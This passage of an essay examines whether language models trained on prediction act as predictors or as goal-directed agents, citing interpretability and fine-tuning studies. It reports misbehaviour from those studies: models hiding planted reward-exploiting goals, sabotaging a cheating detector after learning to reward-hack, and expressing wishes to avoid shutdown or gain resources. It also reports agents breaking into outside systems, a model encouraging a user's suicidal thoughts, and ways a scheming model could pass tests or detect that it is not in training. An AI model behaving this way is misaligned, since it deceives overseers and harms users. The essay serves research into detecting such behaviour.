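After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next. The forecast for the next token is 50/50 in both cases, but the token after that is certain to be 0 following 01 and has a 75% chance of being 1 following 10. A network that kept only its next-token forecast would lose information it needs one step later.

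Shai and colleagues trained transformers on processes of this type, using only next-token prediction. For one process, the beliefs an ideal observer can reach form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the 64 activations at the network's final layer reproduced the fractal, even when the researchers fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern collapsed when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

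A harder process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token forecast. Distances between beliefs inside the network closely matched distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). They matched distances between next-token forecasts much less closely (R² of 0.31). This time the beliefs were spread over several layers, and the last layer alone was not enough to recover them.

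This is good evidence that prediction training can produce a world model, at least for small processes. But tracking beliefs is much more like the averaging over possible diagnoses that an ideal predictor of a doctor's letter would do, and it doesn't involve ranking outcomes or comparing actions. Belief tracking also makes plans harder to identify, because a network that only tracks beliefs already carries information about tokens further ahead. Reading a later word from the activations with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network has chosen that word.

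### Choosing the rhyme before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to a plan in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had also fine-tuned this model to be an assistant, so the result doesn't show what prediction training does by itself.

Researchers built a more readable substitute for part of a language model, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affect one another. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading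 up to it.

The researchers then injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. When they tried the intervention at each position in one poem, it affected the final word only at the line break. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the substitute network misses some plans. They estimated that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

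Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different tool and a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates how much an activation would raise the chance of the model writing each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts. They gave the model a first line about a soldier marching into the night. At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When they replaced the internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the model ended the line with "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

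The change from "coming" to "morning" matters because the model writes that word before the rhyme. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as doing latent planning only if an internal representation causes a particular later word or idea and also shapes the text leading up to it. The soldier couplet and the rabbit couplet both meet this definition. In the rabbit couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" are active at once, which looks like a very small search over candidates. But the standard for choosing between them comes from the poem, which needs a rhyme that makes sense, and that standard no longer applies once the poem ends.

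### How common such plans are

In open models, plans like these seem to be weaker. In *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen-3 family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" before it, and the models that planned this single word had features for "accountant" that caused them to write "an". They report that removing such features changes the output. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

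Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They ran each model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied activations from one run into the other to see whether the model would switch to the other rhyme. Copying them at the line break switched the rhyme in 67% of Gemma-3-27B's completions, but in no more than 7% of any other model's.

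The other models could rhyme too. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, copying the activations at the rhyme word itself redirected about three quarters of the completions. These models apparently look back at the rhyme word when they need it, which is closer to improvising than to planning. Probes could still read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but the models hardly used that information. Treating the probe results as evidence of planning would repeat the mistake discussed under belief tracking, which is to assume that a model uses any information a probe can read.

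In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. They don't know why this model is different. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a Llama model more than twice as large didn't show the effect. However, Ma and Rui tested only one kind of task, with five pairs of prompts per model. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also changed rhymes and answers to questions by steering the activations of many models. According to Ma and Rui, that work likewise found that most open models up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word of the first line.

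### Planning before fine-tuning

Base models are the important cases for the argument about prediction training, but far fewer studies have examined them. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports experiments on two small ones, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test on the Gemma model, a poem's third line ended with "about", and Jacopin suppressed the features for that rhyme while injecting a feature for "around". This raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46%, but only when he injected the feature at the last token of the prompt.

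Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the result on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but corrected the claim after finding that the same intervention had no effect at the line break. The prompt also stopped just before the rhyming word, so the intervention changed only the next word. I think this shows that the features can control a rhyme, but it is weak evidence that a base model chooses one in advance.

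*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) directly compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B. On 13 tasks that involve planning, the tuned model solved all 13 and the base model solved 54%. The base model still planned in many cases. When asked for the formula for tetrahedral numbers, both versions planned towards a "2" that belongs in the right answer, but the base model also planned towards a minus sign that leads to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus sign made the base model answer correctly.

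If this result holds beyond the 13 tasks tested, prediction training by itself can produce short plans, and fine-tuning partly improves the model's choice between them. This supports the claim that prediction training can lead to some form of internal search, but not that the search serves a goal of the model's own, because the target of each plan is a symbol in the answer requested in the prompt.

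Gurnee and colleagues gave a base model and its fine-tuned version the same message from a user who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was gone. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the lens showed words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the fine-tuned model while it was still processing the message. In the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" whether or not the dose was dangerous. The two models gave similar replies. In nine messages that mentioned a bereavement, the base model likewise tended to represent sympathy only when the assistant's reply began.

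This is roughly what one would expect if a base model works out a character's reactions mainly when it has to predict that character, and if fine-tuning then makes the assistant's point of view more permanent. However, the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the representations it picks out account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. It could therefore miss a standing point of view in a base model.

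### Look-ahead in networks trained for reward

Reinforcement learning encourages planning more directly, because the reward depends on the results of the network's actions. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine trained by playing against itself, contains a network that proposes moves without a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this network looks ahead internally.

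"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Altering the activations on squares where later moves in the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves back to those of earlier ones, and a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The interventions show that the network uses information about later moves when it chooses its first.

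*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play instead of only one. This is closer to generating and comparing options than anything in the prediction-trained networks above. But the network's look-ahead varies a lot between positions, so it probably isn't running a uniform search on every move.

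Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes such failures to learned priors that override the look-ahead. The same could happen in a language model. Finding a search inside a network is therefore not enough to show that the search controls the output.

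Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, and some pushes cannot be undone. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) studied a recurrent network, which carries activations over from one time step to the next. The network had an internal plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead, and interventions showed that the plan affected those actions. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. At the start of some levels, the network moved in cycles, which training had rewarded because it gave the network extra time to compute before committing to a plan.

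A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains part of the method. Certain activations record which direction the network will push a box from each square. The network extends planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and puts negative values where there are obstacles. It learned to do this by model-free reinforcement learning, so nobody gave it a planning algorithm or a model of how the game works.

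Both networks therefore have a standard of success that stays the same from one game to the next, which the rhyming models lack. As far as these experiments show, that standard concerns only the board. The Sokoban network drops its plan when the level ends, and the researchers didn't test whether it had any preference about later levels. These results show that a network can learn to plan without anyone designing the planner, but training favours planning much less in a base model, because the model's forecasts don't affect its training text.

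### What a lasting goal would look like

None of these experiments found a lasting goal in a network trained only to predict. To show one, an experimenter would have to find a preference that doesn't come from the current text. Changing such a goal should alter the outputs on many unrelated kinds of text, always in a way that serves the new goal, whereas changing "fight" to "light" alters one line of one poem.

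Researchers can test whether their tools would detect a model's goal by planting one deliberately. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this from users. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was unrelated, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal. The logit lens did not detect either word in the model with the goal.

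Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its activations when it began to answer ordinary coding requests, but not on other prompts. Many of these signs were already present after fine-tuning on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning, so training on text can be enough to create such associations. They still fall short of a goal, because a model can represent the word "reward" every time it answers but not use reward to choose between answers. Looking for words in activations might also miss a goal that no single word describes.

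A stronger test would check whether the model's outputs depend on their consequences. Suppose an engineer will open a valve if the model forecasts "safe" as the next word of an inspection report. The report is already finished, and its contents make "safe" 90% likely. A predictor should give 90% whatever the engineer plans to do, but an agent whose goal is to open the valve has a reason to give a higher probability. The experimenter could then edit the network's internal representation of the engineer so that it represents him as keeping the valve shut if the forecast is "safe". The agent's probability for "safe" should fall, while the predictor's should stay at 90%.

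One such result could be an accident, because the edit might disturb the network in other ways. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with other words, readers and kinds of text, and find that the forecasts still favoured the same outcome. The experimenter would also have to rule out that the network was predicting a character who wanted the valve open, for example by removing every such character from the text.

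An agent waiting for deployment could still give 90% every time, as long as it believed it was in training. The experimenter would then have to find where the network represents whether it is in training, change that, and run the valve test again. Behavioural tests can try to make the model believe it is deployed by using prompts that look like real use, but they work only if the model is fooled.

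## Telling a predictor from an agent before and after fine-tuning

Editing a network's internal representation of an engineer is hard because researchers must first find it. An easier test needs only a prompt. The experimenter shows the model a conversation in which it has already given several careless or harmful answers, then asks another question. A predictor should treat the earlier answers as evidence about who is speaking and continue in the same way. An agent with stable aims has no reason to behave badly just because the conversation shows it doing so before.

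Suppose a predictor starts with a 1% probability that the assistant in the text is careless. A careless assistant gives a bad answer 60% of the time, and a careful one 2% of the time. Each bad answer in the prompt then multiplies the odds of carelessness by 30. After three bad answers, the odds have moved from 99 to 1 against carelessness to about 273 to 1 in favour, and the predictor gives a bad fourth answer a probability of about 60%. An agent that normally gives bad answers 2% of the time should still have a 2% chance of giving one after the same prompt.

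A predictor should also respond to evidence about the group of writers it is predicting. If a model is only predicting what a scheming AI would write, good evidence that most such AIs want stamps should make it write like an AI that wants stamps, whereas a real schemer that wants paperclips would still want paperclips. A schemer's goals can't be inferred from its answers, so a usable test has to rely on evidence about visible behaviour, such as how helpful assistants usually handle a certain request. Even then, an agent that wants to help will also learn from what other helpful assistants do, so the test can rank models against each other but can't show that any one model is a predictor. The test also fails if the model doesn't believe what it is told.

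Repeated sampling can also help tell a predictor from an agent. A predictor averages over all the characters that fit the text, while an agent is only one of them. Suppose 1% of schemers would fall for a certain trap. If the model is predicting a schemer, about 1% of its answers should give the scheme away, and 300 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. If the model is itself a schemer, there is a 99% chance that it recognises the trap, however many samples are taken. The two models could do equal harm in use, but repeated sampling is much more likely to catch the predictor.

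### Questions about shutdown, money and copies

An appendix to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and colleagues, lists questions that might reveal an agent. Some ask whether the model wants things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money, more computing power or not being switched off. Others test whether it would give up something now for a later gain. For instance, the experimenter tells a model trained to be helpful that one unhelpful answer today will let it help far more people in future.

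One test checks whether a model has an incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. The experimenters promise to run whichever experiment the model names, then ask it which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. A model whose goal is to predict correctly has a reason to name a simple experiment with an obvious result. The experimenters then tell the model that they will ignore its answer, ask again, and see whether the preference for simple experiments goes away.

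*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) reported early tests of this type. Larger models more often expressed a wish to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and models trained with more reinforcement learning from human feedback more often expressed a wish to avoid shutdown. A predictor would give the same answers if it were predicting an AI of the kind found in novels. Predicting a person could also produce an expressed wish to avoid shutdown, since most people don't want to be switched off. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested comparing the model's answers with people's. A model that looks far more goal-directed than people do is probably not just predicting a person, although it could still be predicting a very goal-directed character.

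A deceptively aligned model can pass all of these tests by working out which answers its testers hope for, and a model that predicts people well is good at that. It could also fake either result on the test with the bad conversation, since it can predict how a predictor would continue. Hubinger and colleagues offered the questions mainly to see whether a model behaves like a coherent agent, and to start testing whether fine-tuned models are still predictors. They thought the answers might also reveal precursors of deception, but warned against treating a good result as proof that a model isn't deceptive.

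With base models there is a further difficulty. The tester samples text from the model, while training only ever scored its forecasts on text by other people. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* has an example of how far apart these can be. Take a good language model and add a token that never occurs in the training text. Give the new token a probability of 1% at every step, and a probability of 100% once it has appeared. On real text the change costs only

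−ln 0.99 = 0.01 nats per token

but a sample of 1,000 tokens has a 99.996% chance of containing the new token, and from there on the model writes nothing else. It could just as well do anything else from there on, because no training text ever tests what follows that token.

Sometimes a model could do this without increasing its training loss. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every training document are a cryptographic hash of the next 30. Checking that the two halves match is easy, but producing a matching pair one token at a time is very hard, so the halves would always match in training but almost never in text the model generated itself. A model that ran this check would detect after 60 tokens that it was generating text rather than predicting training data, and the predictive loss would not limit what it did next.

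Web pages don't open with hashes, but models tend to fall into loops and other habits that human writers avoid, and a capable model might recognise them. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* uses these cases to argue that a good predictor can be a poor simulator. They also make the behavioural tests less reliable. A base model that writes something strange may only be continuing text unlike its training data, and a base model with a goal might use its own style as a sign that its output is no longer being scored.

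### What a penalised reward does to the probabilities

Almost nobody uses a base model directly. Developers first fine-tune it on sample answers. Hubinger and colleagues regard this step as mostly more prediction training, as long as the samples resemble ordinary text and the model didn't write them. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for answers it writes itself.

In a common version, developers also charge the model for moving away from where it started. They maximise

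J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · D(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the model in training, r(x) is the reward for text x, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here of the new model from the old one. The number β sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the best possible model looks like under this rule:

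π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the base model shows a behaviour 1% of the time, and fine-tuning gives that behaviour a reward of 1 and everything else 0. At β = 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of the behaviour by e⁵, or about 148, so its share rises to 1.484 / (1.484 + 0.99), or about 60%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the share rises to 99.6%.

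This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. With β at 0.1, training has the same effect as conditioning a predictor on evidence that is 22,000 times likelier if the text shows the behaviour than if it doesn't. Without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly.

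Fine-tuning can match ordinary conditioning exactly. Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking people how likely an answer is to have some property, such as being honest, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. When β is 1, the exponential undoes the logarithm, so the new model's probability for each answer is proportional to the base model's probability times the probability that the answer is honest. A smaller β gives the evidence too much weight. If people think one answer is 90% likely to be honest and another 50%, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 1.8 when β is 1, and by about 357 when β is 0.1.

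Under the formula, training doesn't change the ratio between two characters who earn the same reward. Suppose that 49 of every 50 rewarded answers in the example above come from an honest helper and one comes from a schemer who is behaving well. At β = 0.1 the ratio is still 49 to 1 after training, but the schemer's share of all the model's output rises from 0.02% to 2%, because training has removed nearly all the unrewarded answers. If the schemer also flatters the graders and so earns 1.2 where the helper earns 1, its share rises to 13%. Jermyn's Alice raised the same problem for prompts, and here nobody has written a description of the character they want.

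### Whether training only conditions the predictor

Hubinger and colleagues called the hopeful reading of this formula the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. It holds that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces a conditioned predictor rather than an agent whose goal is reward. They considered it plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is true, the advice about careful prompts still applies, and a developer can choose rewards by considering which character they imply. If it is false, changing the condition won't change the model's goal.

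Fine-tuning could turn a predictor into an agent in two ways. The first could happen when path dependence is high. A base model that predicts people already has machinery for simulating their planning. If fine-tuning trains it to produce only one very helpful character, SGD may strip away the rest of the simulation and leave the planner, which the model would then use to choose its own outputs. The second could happen when path dependence is low, because of description length. A prompt supplies the model's condition from outside, but a fine-tuned model has to store the condition in its weights. "What a very helpful, honest assistant would say" may take more bits to store than a simple long-term goal plus the instruction to work out what the graders like. The main argument that prediction is easy to instil was that its goal is short to describe, and a complicated reward removes that advantage.

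Hubinger and colleagues thought the hypothesis was more likely to hold when path dependence is high, because a model that starts as a predictor is then more likely to stay one. They suggested mixing ordinary prediction training into the reinforcement learning so that the model can't discard the rest of its world model.

The formula describes an ideal that real training may miss. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studied rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in much of the training on mathematics and code. As β shrinks to zero, the ideal model becomes the base model conditioned strictly on correctness, with the wrong answers removed and the right ones in their old proportions. But a real network usually can't represent that distribution exactly, and a small β then pushes it towards a different one.

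Dymetman's toy case has five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the time. The second model scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, because its five-point gain in accuracy then outweighs its much greater distance from the base model.

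This may be part of why models lose variety in such training. Say a base model solves every problem in a set 30% of the time, so that 16 attempts almost always include a success. A trained model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the others does far better on one attempt but worse on 16. Dymetman cites several studies that found this pattern, with the trained model sometimes falling below the base model when both get many attempts. He reads it as a sign that training concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had. That partly fits the conditioning hypothesis, since the abilities come from the base model, but a properly conditioned model would have kept its variety. A model can also collapse onto a few answers without having a goal.

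### Three cards

Conditioning on success and maximising reward can also give different results when luck is involved. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

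A predictor learns the game from players who choose at random, and somebody then asks it to continue the record of a winner. Random players win one time in four after starting with a diamond and one time in two after starting with a heart, so two out of three winners started with a heart. The predictor therefore plays a heart first two times out of three, which is a correct prediction but poor play. Because it is imitating a winner, it would have followed a diamond with two more diamonds, but its first choice reflects the random players' later mistakes and not its own skill. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

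Training on the model's own games removes the problem. In the first round, the model plays a diamond first one time in three. If a developer retrains it on those games and conditions on a win again, that becomes one in two, then two in three, then four in five. The odds double each round, so the model approaches perfect play. Penalised reward can get most of the way to perfect play in one step. If the reward for each sequence is its average winnings, then at β = 0.1 the formula gives three diamonds a probability of 97%, compared with 33% from conditioning on a win. So in a game of chance the two procedures differ, and penalised reward, which is the one developers use, is closer to planning.

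Douglas and colleagues describe a similar fault that arises when a predictor simulates an expert who knows more than it does. An expert trader who has private information about whether a share will rise or fall buys or sells accordingly, and always profits. A predictor that can't see this information will buy or sell at random, then expect a profit because every trade in its training data made one. A language model that guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper may likewise treat its guess as evidence that he did, and base later text on it. Retraining the model on its own trades corrects this too, because some of those trades lose money.

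These faults can limit how capable an agent people can get by prompting a pure predictor, even if its predictions are perfect. Removing them means letting the model's outputs affect its later training data, but the argument that prediction training produces myopic models depends on this never happening.

### Teaching Qwen that Qwen is wrong

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) describes an attempt to directly test a fine-tuned model, Alibaba's chat model Qwen3-32B. If the model works by predicting what a character called Qwen3 would say, it should reproduce the mistakes it predicts Qwen3 would make, even when it has the information to avoid them. If the model simply is that character, it should use all the information it has.

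The experimenters wrote about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens, which reported that Qwen3 holds some false belief and also gave the truth. Lipoic acid, for example, helps an enzyme in the body work, and one set of documents described Qwen3 as believing that it doesn't. They trained the model on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages, but never showed it an example of Qwen3 making the mistake. Then they asked it questions under five different opening instructions. Some told it that it was Qwen3, and one told it that it was Claude, Anthropic's assistant.

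The model gave the false answer more often when told it was Qwen3 than when told it was Claude, and most often when told to play the role of Qwen3. The effect was moderate for harmless errors and much weaker for dangerous ones, such as the belief that a toxic gas forms only at industrial temperatures. When the experimenters put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the belief but did not act on it.

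In another test they taught the model that Qwen3's knowledge stops in October 2024, along with many facts from 2025. Before learning the facts, it declined to answer questions about 2025 because of its cut-off date between 36% and 56% of the time. Afterwards it declined 5% of the time as Qwen3, 2% as Claude and 17% when playing the role. Its refusals depended far more on whether it knew the answer than on whether Qwen3 was supposed to know it.

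The experimenters had thought a much stronger effect plausible and called the result negative. They think the model behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen3. Some of the effect may not come from prediction, since the model may read "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act as Qwen3 would. They did not run the test on the base model, so it doesn't show how much the model behaved like a predictor before fine-tuning. The test also can't rule out an agent with other aims, which might imitate Qwen3 just as well.

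*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example that points the other way. In a long conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B's activations moved steadily away from the region typical of its assistant character, and the model ended up encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. Holding the activations within the normal range reduced this behaviour. The assistant's aims were evidently not very stable here, and the model followed what the conversation made likely instead. We would expect this from a predictor in the bad-conversation test, but not from an agent with fixed aims.

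### Narrow training with broad effects

Several experiments since 2025 have changed a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example by recommending that AIs enslave people. In a control experiment, the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, but writing it implied no ill will, and the model fine-tuned on it didn't give the hostile answers.

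A change of character explains this well. People who slip security holes into a stranger's program are often unpleasant in other ways, so a predictor can make such answers more likely by raising the probability of an unpleasant author. The teacher in the control experiment is a different sort of author, so the control need not have this effect. A newly learned wish to harm users would also explain the hostile answers and their absence from the control, but it doesn't easily explain why four out of five answers were normal. A mixture of characters would produce both kinds of answer, whereas an agent hiding its wish would be unlikely to reveal it in one answer out of five.

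*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) reports a result that is even harder to explain with a goal. It fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and the model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. That answer makes sense as a prediction, because an author who uses those names probably lived then, but no goal that a model might have learned from bird names would lead to it. In another experiment, fine-tuning on 90 harmless biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, none of which identified him on its own, was enough to make a model take on his character and views.

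In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere. When asked to help write a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When the researchers told the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

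This result also supports the simulator account because, as with the security class, permission changes what the conduct implies about the character. The case against a new goal is weaker here, though, because this model had been rewarded for results, and an agent that wants reward would have reason to sabotage a cheating detector. Still, a plain desire for reward should have survived the permission, which gave such an agent no reason to care less about reward. Even if the simulator account is right, a character that appears under nearly every prompt and pursues the same goal each time would do much the same damage as an agent.

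### Reading about AI

A predictor that learns from descriptions to expect bad behaviour from AI assistants should play a worse assistant, even if it never sees an example of a bad answer. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* summarises several tests of this. In one, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a base model on documents about Claude exploiting flaws in its reward, and the model then exploited such flaws more. Basic further training reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Documents that described Claude as never exploiting these flaws had the opposite effect.

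Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added such text to the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices in their tests from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misbehaving AI raised it. Some of the difference remained after the models were trained as assistants. Results from Korbak and others (2026) suggest that the benefit is mostly limited to situations like those in the documents and is small compared with the effect of reinforcement learning.

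Training on the documents did not reward the models for behaving well or badly, so their behaviour can be explained without a new goal. The models learned what an AI assistant is like and then predicted one. This is one of the clearer successes of the simulator account, but it is slightly uncomfortable because the web contains a lot of writing about AIs that deceive their makers.

### What the character experiments leave open

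All of these experiments measure which character appears. Scherlis's Azazel, who plays every character while pursuing his own aims, would look like a predictor in each of them. He would play the villain after training on insecure code and the Victorian after training on old bird names, because doing so keeps the loss low. The results are therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow task doesn't usually install a narrow goal, but they hardly reduce the likelihood of a hidden agent behind the characters. Anthropic's persona selection model explains an assistant's behaviour mainly by the character it has learned to play, but Anthropic leaves open whether anything outside that character has aims of its own.

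The AI researcher Beth Barnes criticised the word "simulator" as misleading when people take it literally, and *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* raises the same concern. Its example is a truthful character reviewing a film that doesn't exist. A faithful simulation of that person would admit to never having heard of the film. The model writes the review anyway, because a page that begins like a film review usually goes on to be one. Asking what text would come next in the training data, rather than what the person would do, correctly predicts this output.

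The same question helps with more ambitious uses, such as prompting a model with the set-up of a costly experiment in the hope of reading off the result. If few people have run the experiment, the most likely continuation is whatever someone would have made up for such a page. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* adds that a model given the opening of a strange news story about a politician spreads probability over many possible authors and publications, rather than simulating one person. Even when most of the probability is on a satirical newspaper, it remains divided among the staff who might be writing.

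janus had acknowledged that a prompt usually leaves the real author undetermined, and defenders of the term answer that it at least keeps the model apart from its characters. People who think only of "a predictor" are quick to ask whether the model wants low loss. Much of this is about wording. For the tests, though, "predictor" makes the sharper claim, because it gives a probability for the next answer that an experimenter can check.

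### How much of this applies to the systems of 2026

By 2026, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers had become a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, as Dymetman notes. The best-known method, used to train DeepSeek-R1, includes the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some recent work recommends dropping the penalty because it limits long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, the formula above no longer applies. Stopping training early can partly replace it. Hubinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which an explicit penalty achieved no more true reward than early stopping at the same distance from the starting model, though they doubted that the exact mathematical result still holds when early stopping replaces the penalty.

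Counting training steps would not settle how far a system has moved from prediction. The divergence from the base model is more informative. If training has only filtered the base model's answers, and a fraction A of them would have passed, the divergence is

D = −ln A

Conditioning the base model on a behaviour it shows 1% of the time shifts it by 4.6 nats. Now suppose that training shifts a model by an average of 0.05 nats per token over answers of 10,000 tokens, for a total of 500 nats. Conditioning alone could produce a shift that large only if the condition had a probability of about 1 in 10²¹⁷ under the base model. Some of the shift might be harmless, such as a fixed style of writing. But at such odds, a user learns very little from a description of the system as "the base model, given that it succeeds", and by the earlier arguments about improbable prompts, the implied author might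 not be human.

Developers of leading systems don't routinely publish this number, so nobody outside can say how far fine-tuning has moved each one, though the direction is clearer. Training on long tasks rewards planning over many steps, and success depends on what the model's actions cause, so two of the reasons for expecting a base model to be myopic no longer hold. Hubinger and colleagues also expected a model's understanding of its own situation to become more useful once reinforcement learning begins. The arguments about pure prediction still describe the base model, and they apply to the finished system to the extent that fine-tuning leaves the base model unchanged.

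In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. These incidents are evidence about heavily trained agents, not about base models. To learn whether any of the tendency came from prediction training, a developer would have to put a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning in the same situation. Even if that copy broke in too, it might only be predicting what an agent would do there.
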